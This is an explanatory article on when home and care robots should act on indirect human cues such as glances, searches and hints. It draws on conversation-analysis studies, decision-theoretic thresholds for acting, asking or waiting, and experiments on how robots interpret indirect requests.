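# When Home and Care Robots Should Act on Indirect Human Cues

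## What an indirect cue is and what it means for a robot to act on one

Home and care robots do physical work around people where they live, such as carrying things, tidying and folding laundry. Some care robots also handle the person directly. Most start a task when someone asks for it. People who share a home also help one another without being asked, and researchers have tried for more than fifteen years to build robots that can do the same. The difficulty is that these robots must rely on indirect cues. An indirect cue is anything a person does or says, or any state of the room, that suggests a need without asking for a specific action. An unprompted action is a physical action that a robot takes in response to such a cue, without an explicit request.

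A person's glance around a room can be a wordless request, a sign that they need something, or nothing that concerns the robot. Suppose someone washing vegetables turns away from the sink with dripping hands and looks around the kitchen, where a robot is standing by the door. They may be looking for the robot because they want it to bring the towel. They may have lost the towel and be looking for it without thinking of the robot. Or they may be checking whether the pan has boiled, and be about to wipe their hands on their trousers.

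### How people come to help one another

People face this puzzle all day and mostly manage it. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday interaction down to tenths of a second, have described how they do it. In *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) examined about 300 cases from videos of friends, relatives and colleagues speaking American or British English. By "recruitment" they mean any way in which one person comes to help another with a practical difficulty of the moment, whether or not anyone asked. They distinguish five methods, on a continuum from most to least explicit.

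| Method | Filmed case | What the helper has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Graham has rolled a cigarette and asks Daniel to pass the matches, pointing at them | Almost nothing |
| Report of trouble | Kerry complains about eating dinner in front of the researchers' camera; James offers to turn it off | A solution |
| Alert | Travis, signing a form on his knee, says "oh god"; Kevin holds out a stack of papers to lean on | What the trouble is, and a solution |
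| Visible display of trouble | Mark tilts his head at a picture that is upside down for him; Rachael lifts the book so that he can see | That the movement shows a trouble, what it is, and a solution |
| Trouble that others foresee | Becky gets up to answer her phone; Shannon slides her chair out of the way | All of this, before any trouble has appeared |

The sharpest division is between a request and the less direct cues. In his request, Graham names the solution himself and obliges Daniel to supply it, whereas a report, an alert or a display only creates an opportunity to help. Kendrick and Drew's evidence is the form of the replies, since James and Kevin both speak as if making an offer rather than complying with a request. An offer can also be refused. Kevin watched Travis write for about 0.6 seconds before holding out the papers, and Travis turned them down, saying "no. I'll cope."

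Spoken remarks fall on both sides of this divide. "I need that pen back actually" includes the solution and works much like a request, while "I need to plan my Shakespeare lesson" states a difficulty and leaves the listener to think of a solution. "It's cold in here" is like the second remark. A robot that closes the window, turns up the heating or fetches a blanket has chosen the remedy itself, and it can be right that the person is cold but wrong that they want a blanket.

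The continuum sorts cues by how much a helper must infer, but it does not give the probability that someone who produces a cue wants help. Kendrick and Drew built their collection around recruitment, so it cannot show how often people tilt their heads or mutter "oh god" without wanting anything from anyone. A robot needs that base rate and has to get it from another source.

### Looking and searching

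For the person with wet hands, the most useful distinction comes from a follow-up study of a single kind of display. Drew and Kendrick (2018), in *Searching for Trouble*, separate looking at something from visibly searching for it. Someone who looks in a certain direction generally knows what is there. Someone who searches has trouble finding a thing, and the body shows it:

- the head sweeps from side to side across a table or a room;
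- the face moves in close to a small area, such as a keyboard;
- the hands hover, feel around or lift things;
- the trunk leans towards the likely place;
- the person walks about, opening cupboards and drawers.

In one recording, a woman at a dinner table reaches out, stops with her hand in the air, turns her head from left to right, then lifts a packet and looks under it. Another diner asks what she needs. In a kitchen, a man opens a cupboard and closes it without taking anything out. He turns one way and then the other, steps towards the sink, and then asks loudly for the oven mitt. He then takes one out of a drawer.

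A robot could in principle detect these movements, and a sweep of the head with the hands held still in mid-air is better evidence of a lost towel than a glance at the stove. But helping only when people search would be a poor rule. Drew and Kendrick also describe a woman who glances down at a phone on the floor when a friend asks whether she has to leave soon for a class. She shows no particular difficulty in finding anything, but a third woman follows her glance, checks the time on the phone and shows it to her. The glance was enough because the question had already made the time relevant. A visible search, meanwhile, creates an occasion to help but does not guarantee that anyone will.

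Watching someone search also doesn't reveal what they are looking for. Until the man in the kitchen said "oven mitt", he could have been looking for a lid or a spoon. So a robot has to infer both whether a person wants help and what help they want. It can be fairly sure of the first while knowing little about the second, as the diner was when asking "what do you need?"

A robot also has to judge how long to wait before acting on a cue. At a barbecue in Kendrick and Drew's collection, a woman freezes with her fingers on her chin and her brow furrowed, turns her head slowly, and finds the lighter she wanted. The search takes about two seconds, and nobody else sees it. Kendrick and Drew suggest that solving a difficulty alone can take precedence over getting help with it. If so, a short search is weak evidence that someone wants help, and a robot in most kitchens loses little by waiting a few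 seconds. But it cannot wait that long when an unsteady person is getting up from a chair.

### Signals that people mean and signs that they do not

Some wordless cues are deliberate. A person who holds out a jar with a tight lid to someone nearby expects that person to take it, and a robot should treat the gesture almost like a spoken request. People give other cues without meaning to, while they are busy with something else. Kendrick (2025) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Recruitment* that recruitment "is not necessarily intentional".

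The clearest case comes from a gathering before a street fair, where Dustin twirls his nearly empty glass and the ice cubes rattle. Tyler hears it, looks up from his phone, takes the glass and mixes another drink. Kendrick and Drew conclude from the order of Dustin's movements that he was settling the last of the liquid for a final sip. He had begun to lift the glass towards his mouth, but gave up when Tyler reached for it and then said thank you. A log of that evening would contain a cue, an action and the user's thanks, so anyone who counts accepted help as correctly recognised need would count this as a success, although Tyler had probably misread the cue.

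The opposite failure appears in a recording of two friends, Liz and Charlotte, on the grass. Liz touches her lip, which could mean she is thinking, and then begins to rub it, which more strongly suggests dry skin. Charlotte turns away at that moment, so Liz has to ask for the moisturiser.

The line between deliberate signals and by-products of behavior is not sharp. When people know that someone may notice and help, they have a reason to exaggerate a search or repeat a movement, so a by-product can become a signal. People who live with an attentive robot may well learn to do this. Until they do, the difference affects whether the robot has permission to respond. Gesturing at a robot invites some response, but swaying, shivering or leaving a cup near the edge of a table does not by itself, even when the person needs help.

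### Four degrees of initiative and two ways to be wrong

A robot that has noticed the wet hands can respond with four degrees of initiative. It can wait until someone asks for help, notify the person that the towel is on the oven door, suggest fetching it, or act by bringing it without asking. Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Does It Affect You?*, built a similar scale into a tutoring robot and called the last level "Intervention", in which the robot gives the solution and selects the answer on the student's laptop. "Act" is a clearer name for that level because "intervention" can also mean anything a robot starts by itself, including a remark.

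Whether a response is spoken or physical does not by itself determine which of these degrees it belongs to. Kevin made his suggestion partly with his arm, by holding the papers where Travis could choose whether to take them. A robot that fetches the towel and stops within reach has acted without asking, but it still lets the person decide whether to take the towel. If it starts drying the person's hands, that is an overreach, a physical action that goes further than the cue and the person's permission justify.

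A robot can make two kinds of error at any moment. A false intervention is one that the person did not want or need. A missed need is a moment when the person wanted help and the robot did nothing. Wanting has to count as well as needing, because people may prefer to manage despite difficulty, as Travis did when he plainly had trouble writing on his knee. Kendrick and Drew similarly remark that people in later life may have to seek help with making a bed but would perhaps rather still do it themselves. If two robots read cues equally well, the one that steps in more readily will miss fewer needs but make more false interventions. The right balance depends on how bad each error is and on the robot's action threshold, which is the probability that help is wanted above which acting is the best choice.

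The consequences of a mistake change once the robot moves. A person can dismiss a mistaken offer of a towel in a second by saying "no", but a mistaken movement can break things or bring a heavy machine into contact with someone who did not expect it. 1X's NEO, a humanoid for the home, has hands with touch sensing and force control, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) still treats crushed glassware as the hard part of the job. Even a gentle and competent movement can do harm that an apology does not undo, by moving things from where people left them. A cook who set the knife to the left of the board will reach to the left for it, and someone with poor sight or a failing memory may have to search a tidied table for what they need.

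Waiting can still be unsafe. If a person is about to fall, a well-phrased warning may come too late to prevent physical harm.

### What home robots can do at the end of 2026

Robots have quickly become better at physical chores. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never entered. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a version without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports 237 successes in 420 trials (*机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*, 2026). According to 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure gave no credit for partly finished tasks, so a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living room task, and any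 safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere, but the objects in these homes were new to them.

The robots look more capable under more familiar conditions. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids open doors, hang up clothes and reset a bedroom in under two minutes. The robots on sale are more limited. 1X's order page, *NEO*, lists "basic autonomy" for early owners, with US deliveries starting in 2026. For complex tasks the robot does not know, a company employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times.

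In *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, 龚 (2026) describes watching two wheeled robots spread a quilt from opposite sides of a bed at a technology fair in Wuzhen in November. One paused whenever the other lost its grip. A robot dog shown by China Mobile comes closer to acting on indirect cues. Its developers say that when its owner walks in, it can switch on the air conditioning and air purifier according to the weather and the owner's habits, and that it can lead people to objects they have lost. The second ability is relevant here because visibly searching is an indirect cue that someone has lost something, but the crowd in the hall disrupted the demonstration.

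Figure chose its three chores in advance, so its 56% success rate measures how well a robot carries out a task, not whether it would know when to start. If a robot read cues correctly eight times in ten and then finished the job at Figure's rate, the person would get the right help about 45% of the time, because the two rates multiply. Handing over a towel is easier than making a bed, so the rate for small favours should be higher. But an action that fails halfway can leave a person worse off than no action.

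Speed also matters more when a robot acts on an indirect cue than it does in ordinary housework. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimated that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. They judged that this matters little for chores, because a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. But the person with wet hands needs a towel right away, and will have dried their hands on their trousers by the time a slow robot brings one.

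A care robot must also be able to touch someone immediately and without being asked, for example to steady a person who gets up unsteadily. None of Figure's three chores involves this. Some machines at the Wuzhen fair did touch people, including massage arms and a walking exoskeleton that an older visitor put on with the staff's help, but those people had agreed to the contact before it began.

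## Decision models for acting, asking or waiting

A robot that sees someone rise unsteadily has to choose a response before it can know what the person wants. Decision theory, the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain, weighs the good that help would do if the person wants it against the harm it would do if they don't. Someone still has to estimate the benefit, the harm and how likely each is. But the comparison shows why a robot that is confident enough to fetch a glass may not be confident enough to take the person's arm, which could do more harm if the help is unwanted.

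### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that the person wants a particular piece of help, given what the robot has observed. B is the benefit of help they want, H is the harm of help they do not want, and q is the burden of asking, such as the interruption. Each option is scored relative to waiting, which scores 0. B therefore includes whatever the person would suffer if nobody helped, so it is large for a fall.

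A robot that acts without asking does good with probability p and harm with probability 1 − p. Its average score is

pB − (1 − p)H

which is above 0 when p exceeds H/(B + H). If asking is impossible, that is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so if unwanted help does nine times as much harm as wanted help does good, the robot should act only above 0.9.

Now suppose the robot can ask and the person answers reliably. It helps only after a yes, and it pays q either way, so asking scores

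pB − q

and beats waiting when p exceeds q/B. Acting at once beats asking when the expected harm of unwanted help, (1 − p)H, is smaller than q, which means that p exceeds 1 − q/H. Between those two values the robot should ask. If q is greater than BH/(B + H), the band closes, a question is never worth its cost, and the single threshold applies again.

This way of reasoning about assistance goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the machine can start something. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from an email's text how likely its reader was to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. Horvitz gave separate values to acting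 and not acting, both when the user wanted the service and when the user did not. B and H above are differences between those values.

Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with the situation. The threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted window is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because inaction then does more harm. Both effects can apply in a kitchen, where interrupting a cook who is draining a heavy pan is disruptive, but the cook may also badly need the sink cleared.

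### Three worked cases

The values below are illustrative and come from no measurement.

| Case | B | H | q | Ask from | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a glass | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Taking someone's arm | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Catching a fall | 500 | 100 | no time to ask | – | about 0.17 |

A person sits down to eat and glances at the cupboard where the glasses are. If the robot estimates a probability of 0.3 that the person wants a glass, fetching one scores 1.6 and asking scores 2, so it should ask. At 0.7, fetching scores 6.4 and asking scores 6, so it should fetch the glass. If the person is on the phone and cannot answer, the threshold for fetching drops from 0.5 to 0.17. A robot that can ask therefore acts on its own less often, because asking scores higher than fetching when the probability is between 0.17 and 0.5.

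Taking a person's arm has the same benefit, and asking first carries the same penalty, so the robot should start asking at the same value of p. But it should almost never take an arm without asking. Even at p = 0.95, taking the arm without asking scores 4.5, while asking first scores 8.5.

For the fall, the threshold is low because preventing one fall is worth five unnecessary grabs. At the threshold, five in six grabs are unnecessary. If someone gets up unsteadily ten times a day, each time with p just above 0.17, the robot would grab them unnecessarily about eight times a day. The person may find this unacceptable even though it follows from the formula, and a designer who sees this result should doubt the figure of 100 for H before blaming the person.

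Many real cases lie between the arm and the fall: there is time to ask, but waiting for the answer reduces the benefit. If only a fraction d of the benefit is left once the person has answered, asking scores pdB − q, and acting at once is better when p exceeds (H − q)/(H + (1 − d)B). With the fall's B and H and q = 1, this threshold is 0.99 if the answer comes in time to save the whole benefit and 0.28 if the delay halves it. A robot already within reach can therefore ask in situations where one across the room would have to lunge or do nothing.

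### Hidden goals and people who know that they have a helper

A single p doesn't capture the difficulty with the man looking for an oven mitt, who clearly wanted something before anyone could tell what. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) modelled this situation in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. The person begins with one goal from a finite list, such as the dishes they might cook. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant uses each of the person's moves as evidence about the goal before choosing the action with the lowest expected cost to the person. The assistant can always do nothing, and it does so when no other action would lower that cost.

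The robot must therefore multiply two probabilities to get the p it compares with the thresholds. If it is 90% sure that the man wants an object, and gives the mitt a 40% chance of being that object, then p for fetching the mitt is 0.36. With the numbers from the glass example, the robot should ask. "What do you need?" is a better question than "Do you want the oven mitt?" because the answer to the second would usually be no.

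Turn-taking also makes waiting worth more than the 0 it scores in a one-off choice. A second of watching may tell the robot what it would otherwise have to ask, and the only drawback is the delay. For example, the woman at the barbecue found her lighter after two seconds, so the robot had no need to bring her one or ask if she wanted it.

Finding the best policy in this model is very hard to compute, so Fern and colleagues also analysed a simpler version, in which an assistant's unhelpful actions never hurt the person, who just ignores them. In that version, H and the action threshold are both 0, so the assistant should always try its best guess. The assumption suits software such as their folder-suggestion assistant, because suggesting the wrong folder does no damage. On 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, with a simulated user, the assistant cut the average from 2.6 clicks with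 the Windows default to 1.23. But a robot that grips a person's wrist wrongly can hurt them, so care robots should not use this version.

Even a model built for the home can leave out the harm an action does. *NOPA* (2023) applies the hidden-goal approach to home assistants. It scores the helper by the probability that the person's goal is met, minus a penalty that depends only on the helper's action. Carrying a cup away therefore gets the same score whether or not its owner had finished with it, unless losing the cup keeps the owner from the goal.

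Fern's model also treats the person as part of the surroundings and assumes they pursue their goal as if no assistant were there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person as a second player alongside the robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

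One of their examples shows how teaching changes behaviour. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Without the robot, they would make two paperclips. But the robot might read that as a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own two items but can lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

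Someone who turns their head to scan a table more widely than the search requires is making the same trade, so the robot should treat the movement as strong evidence. If people in a household regularly signal this way, the robot can also treat the absence of a signal as some evidence that they want it to stay out of the way. Neither inference is safe with a visitor who does not know what the robot can see, or with someone whose dementia prevents them from learning it.

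Later work has made these games easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. But the examples are still much simpler than household tasks. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the example is a robot that must work out which of two block shapes a person is building.

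### Help measured against a day without the robot

The thresholds deal with one moment at a time, whereas a misplaced cup may cost its owner nothing until the evening. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, define a robot's usefulness over a whole sequence of events. People pursue goals whose value varies: a meal is worth more to someone hungry, and watering the plants is worth more when the soil is dry. Each action a person takes towards a goal has a cost, which covers physical effort but also depends on boredom, fatigue and how much they enjoy the task. The robot's net value is

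(value of goals achieved with the robot − value achieved without it) − (effort with the robot − effort without it)

where "without it" refers to the events that would have unfolded if the person had been alone. Effort formally includes the robot's own wear and electricity, which researchers often set to zero.

A robot can add net value by doing part of a task that the person would have finished anyway, or by completing one that would have gone undone. It can also free time for something better. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. Once a robot makes the toast and hash browns, the person has time to cook a vegetable omelette. The robot loses value when its mistakes leave the person with things to put back or redo.

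The comparison with the robot's absence also accounts for favours that people accept but don't need. Without Tyler, Dustin would have had the last sip from his rattling glass, so the value of Tyler's help is how much better a second drink was than that sip. The person with wet hands would have dried them on their trousers within seconds, so B is small for the towel even if the robot is certain that they want it.

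Outside a simulation, however, nobody can observe the same day both with and without the robot. The day without the robot has to be estimated, and people change their habits once a robot is around. In Patel and Chernova's simulations, this change removed much of the apparent skill of two earlier methods.

The same paper sorts robots into levels by what they are not told:

- **L0, reactive assistance:** the robot has the person's goal and knows how the person will act.
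- **L1, collaborative proactive assistance:** the robot has the goal but must infer how the person will go about it.
- **L2, unprompted proactive assistance:** the robot has neither, and must work from the current state and what it has seen before.

A robot on an assembly line with a fixed order of steps can be at L0. A robot that has heard "I'm making soup" but does not know whether the cook will chop or peel next is at L1. Most indirect cues put a robot at L2. "It's cold in here" is harder to classify because it reveals a difficulty without stating a goal, but a robot that hears it still has to choose the remedy.

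The levels measure missing information, and they are a separate scale from wait, notify, suggest and act. A robot's level therefore does not determine how much initiative it should take. For example, an L2 robot might only ask questions, while an L0 robot might lift someone out of bed.

### Where the values come from

A robot can learn p from data by recording how often people with wet hands turn out to want a towel. B, H and q are harder to determine. Boger, Poupart and colleagues had to set such values in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005), for a system that talks people through washing their hands. They gave 300 points for finishing and 3 for each new step, and subtracted 4 to 7 for each spoken prompt, with larger deductions for more detailed prompts. In their view, data can show how people respond to prompts but cannot supply the rewards.

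Those choices affect when the system should prompt. If the only benefit counted is the points for finishing, a prompt with a penalty of 7 is worthwhile when it raises the chance of clean hands by little more than two percentage points. A designer who thought prompts humiliating and set the penalty at 60 would require a gain of 20 percentage points.

Boger and colleagues found that caregivers often struggle to put a number on such things but "recognize a good policy when they see it". They therefore planned to have caregivers criticise the system's behaviour, and to adjust the values until the behaviour matched their feedback. This is probably the most practical method for a home robot too, but the person who lives with the robot should also give feedback, because a caregiver may care more about clean hands and the person washing them more about being left alone.

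Patel and Chernova also call these costs personal, dependent on context and hard to quantify. In their planner, moving an object becomes an option once confidence exceeds 0.1, subject to further checks on timing and past rejections. By the first formula, this threshold implies that the harm from a misplaced object is about a ninth of the benefit from a well-placed one, which may be right for a cereal bowl but seems too low for reading glasses.

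Rough values are good enough for some decisions. If the harm of taking an arm uninvited is 20 rather than 100, the threshold for skipping the question is 0.95, and if it is 500, the threshold is 0.998. The robot should ask in practically every case, so designers need not agree on the figure. The choice of H matters more when the robot must decide whether to catch someone who may be falling. With H at 25, the robot should catch the person if p is at least about 0.05. With H at 500, for someone whom a sudden grip could injure or terrify, p should be at least 0.5. A single factory setting for catching falls would therefore be wrong for many of the people who need it. Extreme thresholds also require an accurate p. A threshold of 0.99 is useless if the robot cannot distinguish 0.99 from 0.9, and only testing can establish whether it can.

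### Answers that cannot be trusted

The benefit of asking comes from the person's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or announce an action and let a person allow or stop it. The paper proves that if the person always chooses well, announcing is never worse than the other two options, even when the robot is nearly sure. Announcing carries no penalty in this game, and when q is 0 in the formulas above, the robot should likewise ask at any p between 0 and 1.

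The result weakens when people choose badly. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. They add that the argument depends on the passenger's limited capacity to reason and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Care robots will serve both kinds of user, and if designers mistake frailty for poor judgement, their robots will ignore competent people.

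Two kinds of wrong answer have opposite effects on when a robot should ask. One is saying yes to unwanted help, out of politeness or because agreeing is easier than working out the question. If someone accepts unwanted help one time in ten, the probability that they want help must exceed 0.55, rather than 0.1, before asking to take their arm is better than waiting. If they accept it half the time, the threshold rises to 0.85. Below these thresholds, the robot does better to keep its distance and watch, because a yes from such a person is weak permission.

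Other people refuse help they want because they don't want to be a bother. For them the model has a disturbing consequence, because the less a robot trusts a person's no, the less reason the model gives it to ask. Suppose someone is unsteady on the stairs, with the fall's B and H, a q of 1 and enough time for a question. If their refusals are reliable, the robot should grab them without asking only when the probability that they want help is above 0.99. If they refuse three times in ten when they want help, the threshold falls to 0.40, and at that probability most grabs would be unwanted.

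Dementia makes both errors more likely and may leave the person unable to answer. Boger and colleagues note that designers cannot reasonably expect people with moderate-to-severe dementia to give explicit feedback, such as pressing a button. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a later version of the handwashing system that estimates how aware and responsive a person is from their movements. The system can do nothing, give a prompt or call a human caregiver. Any model for people whose answers are unreliable should include the option of calling a caregiver, so that the robot has someone else to ask.

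### Questions that add up

The formulas use the same penalty, q, for each question, regardless of how many the robot has already asked. At p = 0.1, the lowest value at which asking about the glass breaks even, ten questions lose 10 points and lead on average to one wanted glass, worth 10. If each question in a day irritates the person a little more than the last, so that the penalty rises from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, the same ten questions lose 55 points.

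Hoey and colleagues built part of this into their system, which adds a penalty for a second prompt in a row. It penalizes more specific prompts more heavily than basic ones, because they can make people feel less independent, and it penalizes any prompt more when the person is aware of what they are doing.

However, raising q also lowers the value of p at which the robot should act without asking. When q rises from 1 to 2 for the glass, asking is never the best choice, and the robot should fetch the glass whenever p is above 0.17. People may want this for small favours, but unrequested glasses can be as irritating as repeated questions, so a designer who lets q grow with repetition should let H grow as well. The problem barely arises for the arm, because doubling q only lowers the threshold for acting without asking from 0.99 to 0.98.

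### A right not to be touched

All these models treat unwanted touch as a penalty, and a large enough benefit or a high enough probability outweighs any finite penalty. Many people would say that once they have refused, no expected benefit makes it acceptable for someone to take hold of them.

Raising H to account for a refusal, as a defender of the models might suggest, does not ensure that the robot respects it. If "don't touch me" raises H from 100 to 2,000 in the case of the fall, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.8. This seems to balance the person's wishes with their safety, but a robot that is 85% sure of a fall would still overrule a clear refusal. Making H infinite would raise the threshold to 1, and the robot would then let anyone fall, including people who would have welcomed help.

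A better approach is to first establish which actions the person's consent permits, or the law where consent is impossible, and then use the thresholds to choose among them. Patel and Chernova allow for this. They place fixed legal and ethical constraints above the calculation of value, and they call it an ethical problem to arbitrate between a user's preferences and the values that a doctor or caregiver sets to protect the user's well-being.

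Standing permission is consent that a person gives in advance for a specific kind of action and can later withdraw. It suits a fall best because the person can decide calmly, while there is time to ask. Someone might allow the robot to catch them but never to take their arm on the stairs. The decision model would then determine only how sure the robot must be that the person is falling before it catches them.

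## Experiments on indirect requests and tone of voice

To use these thresholds, a robot needs an estimate of p, the probability that someone wants a particular piece of help. What people say is often the best evidence for p, but they do not always make requests directly. At a dinner table, "Can you reach the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but it is nearly always a request for the salt. "It's cold in here" describes the temperature and may also be a request to close the window. Linguists call requests made through questions or statements like these indirect speech acts.

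"Can you pass the salt?" works by convention. English speakers use "Can you...?", "Could I get...?" and "I need you to..." for requests so routinely that listeners hardly have to think about them. "It's cold in here" is a hint, which the listener needs context to interpret. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung et al., 2026) grades hints by how much inference they require. "I wish we had some fresh air" mentions what the speaker wants, so the listener needs only one step to infer a request to open the window. "The air feels stuffy" takes at least two, because the listener must also infer what the speaker wants. The same is true of "It's cold in here."

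A robot that passes the salt after "Can you reach the salt?" is carrying out a request, not acting unprompted. Only a hint leaves the robot to decide whether anyone wants something done, and what. The question about the salt is conventionally a request, but not always. A physiotherapist who asks it may be testing a patient's shoulder, and a robot that passed the salt would spoil the test.

### Robots that take people literally

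Until about ten years ago, it was unclear how often people make indirect requests to robots, since there is no obvious reason to be polite to a machine. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) presented experimental evidence that people tend to phrase instructions to robots indirectly, especially where social conventions are strong. Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, compared two settings. The two papers are not fully independent, because the earlier one includes a preliminary analysis of some of the same data.

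The 2018 experiment was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. Of the 49 participants, aged 19 to 69, some ordered three courses from a robot waiter, and the others told a robot to knock down three coloured towers of cans. People have familiar phrases for ordering food but not for telling a robot to knock things down. In each setting, the robot acted on indirect requests for half the participants and took such requests literally for the other half. The literal robot answered "Could you...?" with "Yes, I am able to do that" and "I need you to..." with "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact", and then asked for the order again.

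Of the 295 utterances about the task, 52% were indirect. Participants averaged 75% indirect in the restaurant and 16% in the demolition. (The paper's discussion section gives 69% for the restaurant, but only 75% fits the overall average of 46%.) People will probably speak to a home robot in both ways, because asking for a towel is as routine as ordering water, but few people have a habitual way of asking a machine to turn them over in bed.

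The robot that took people literally made the work slower. Participants needed a median of six utterances to get through the three orders with it, compared with four for the robot that understood them. They rated the literal robot 8 out of 10 for ease of interaction and the other robot 10. One restaurant customer made about ten failed attempts to get a glass of water, including "Can I have one water?", "I'll take one water" and "May you please bring me one water?", and at one point fell silent for 16 seconds. The customer never tried "Bring me water". "My order is water" finally worked, and the customer used the same wording for the next requests, "My order is two cakes" and "My order is noodles".

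People can therefore adapt their requests, though not always to the simplest form. Williams and colleagues suspect that participants might have avoided indirect requests altogether if someone had explained the robot's limits at the start. Seven participants, all of whom had interacted with the literal robot, said they would be more direct next time. One of them planned to speak to it "very literally, not like a human".

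The percentages measure how often people phrase a request indirectly. The experiment cannot show how often a remark phrased that way is a request, because every participant had three things to ask for. Kendrick and Drew's recordings cannot show this either.

### How a robot can infer a request

The 2017 article also introduced a method for inferring the intended meaning, which handled every indirect request in the article's experiments. *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, by Briggs and Scheutz, walks through a method of this kind on a small humanoid robot. Its rules link wording, in a given context, to two sets of beliefs, one based on the literal meaning and the other on the intended meaning. Each rule also includes a number for how much the wording might offend, which helps the robot choose polite wording of its own.

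Suppose someone tells the robot "I need you to turn right":

1. The speech recogniser and parser convert the sound into a structured form: a statement, from this speaker to the robot, that the speaker needs the robot to turn right.
2. A rule for statements of this form supplies the literal belief, which is that the speaker wants the robot to believe in this need. It also supplies the intended one, which is that the speaker wants the robot to be turning right.
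3. The robot deals with the literal meaning first. A statement calls for little reply, so it says "Okay".
4. The intended meaning prompts the robot to consider a new goal. It reasons about whether it is obliged and permitted to turn right, adopts the goal and turns.

Keeping both meanings lets the robot respond to both. When asked "Can you stop?", it says "Yes" and then stops. If it is doing something more important when someone asks whether it could fetch a glass of water, it can answer that it is able to but is busy. The check in step 4 also matters for safety. When the person told the robot to go straight, it refused because it had detected no support ahead.

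The weakness is how the robot treats hints. In the walkthrough, the robot takes a statement literally unless a special rule covers it, so from "It's cold in here" it would conclude only that the speaker wants it to believe the room is cold. A programmer could add a rule that treats complaints about cold as requests for heat, but the robot would then turn up the heating when someone described a cold cellar to a friend. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* responds to this kind of difficulty by requiring that the speaker have certain beliefs and intentions before a form of words counts as indirect. A robot then needs evidence of those beliefs and intentions, so it must again estimate what the person wants.

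### What people gain from being understood

Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Can you pass that tool?*, studied indirect requests during physical work at a table. The 36 participants, whose average age was 24, each did three tasks with TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm. They built a structure from foam bricks, sorted nine cubes by texture and version, and polished a six-sided block that the robot held and turned. In the sorting task, only the person could feel the textures and only the robot could read the versions from printed markers, so the two had to exchange information.

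Two experimenters secretly controlled the robot. One moved the arm from behind a one-way mirror, and the other sat by the emergency button and chose the robot's replies. The robot acted on indirect requests for half the participants, but for the rest it acted only on imperatives and took everything else literally. It could answer "Let's move on to the third column" with "It's a good suggestion" and do nothing.

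After each task, participants rated the collaboration on four scales. Zhang and colleagues analysed the ratings with a regression model for ordered answers, allowing for differences between participants, tasks and questions. Under the software's default setting, each coefficient below can be converted into the factor by which the odds of a higher rating rise when the robot understands indirect requests. The coefficients are not standardised effect sizes.

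| Rating | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of the teamwork | 0.96 (0.17 to 1.75) | 2.6 |
| Working towards the same goal | 2.31 (1.02 to 3.60) | 10 |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 1.11 (0.14 to 2.07) | 3 |
| Human-likeness | 2.71 (1.39 to 4.03) | 15 |

All four effects are statistically significant, but with 18 people in each group the intervals are wide. The odds of a higher trust rating could be anywhere from 15% higher to eight times higher. The ratings measure how the teamwork felt, not how quickly or accurately the pairs worked.

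The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the robot that understood indirect requests. The other robot refused even "Can you move it to here please?", so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from understanding hints rather than everyday polite requests. The hidden operators also never misinterpreted participants, whereas a real robot that tries to interpret hints will sometimes act when nobody wanted anything. The ratings do not reflect such errors. Zhang and colleagues also excluded people with strongly negative attitudes to talking or working with robots, who might be the least forgiving of them.

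In interviews, participants most often said they spoke indirectly to be polite. One said that an indirect request leaves a teammate free to refuse. Others said that indirect requests took less effort because they could say what was on their minds, whereas they had to compose a direct command like a prompt for a chatbot. Some participants whose robot took requests literally went back to indirect phrasing even after they had worked out why it failed.

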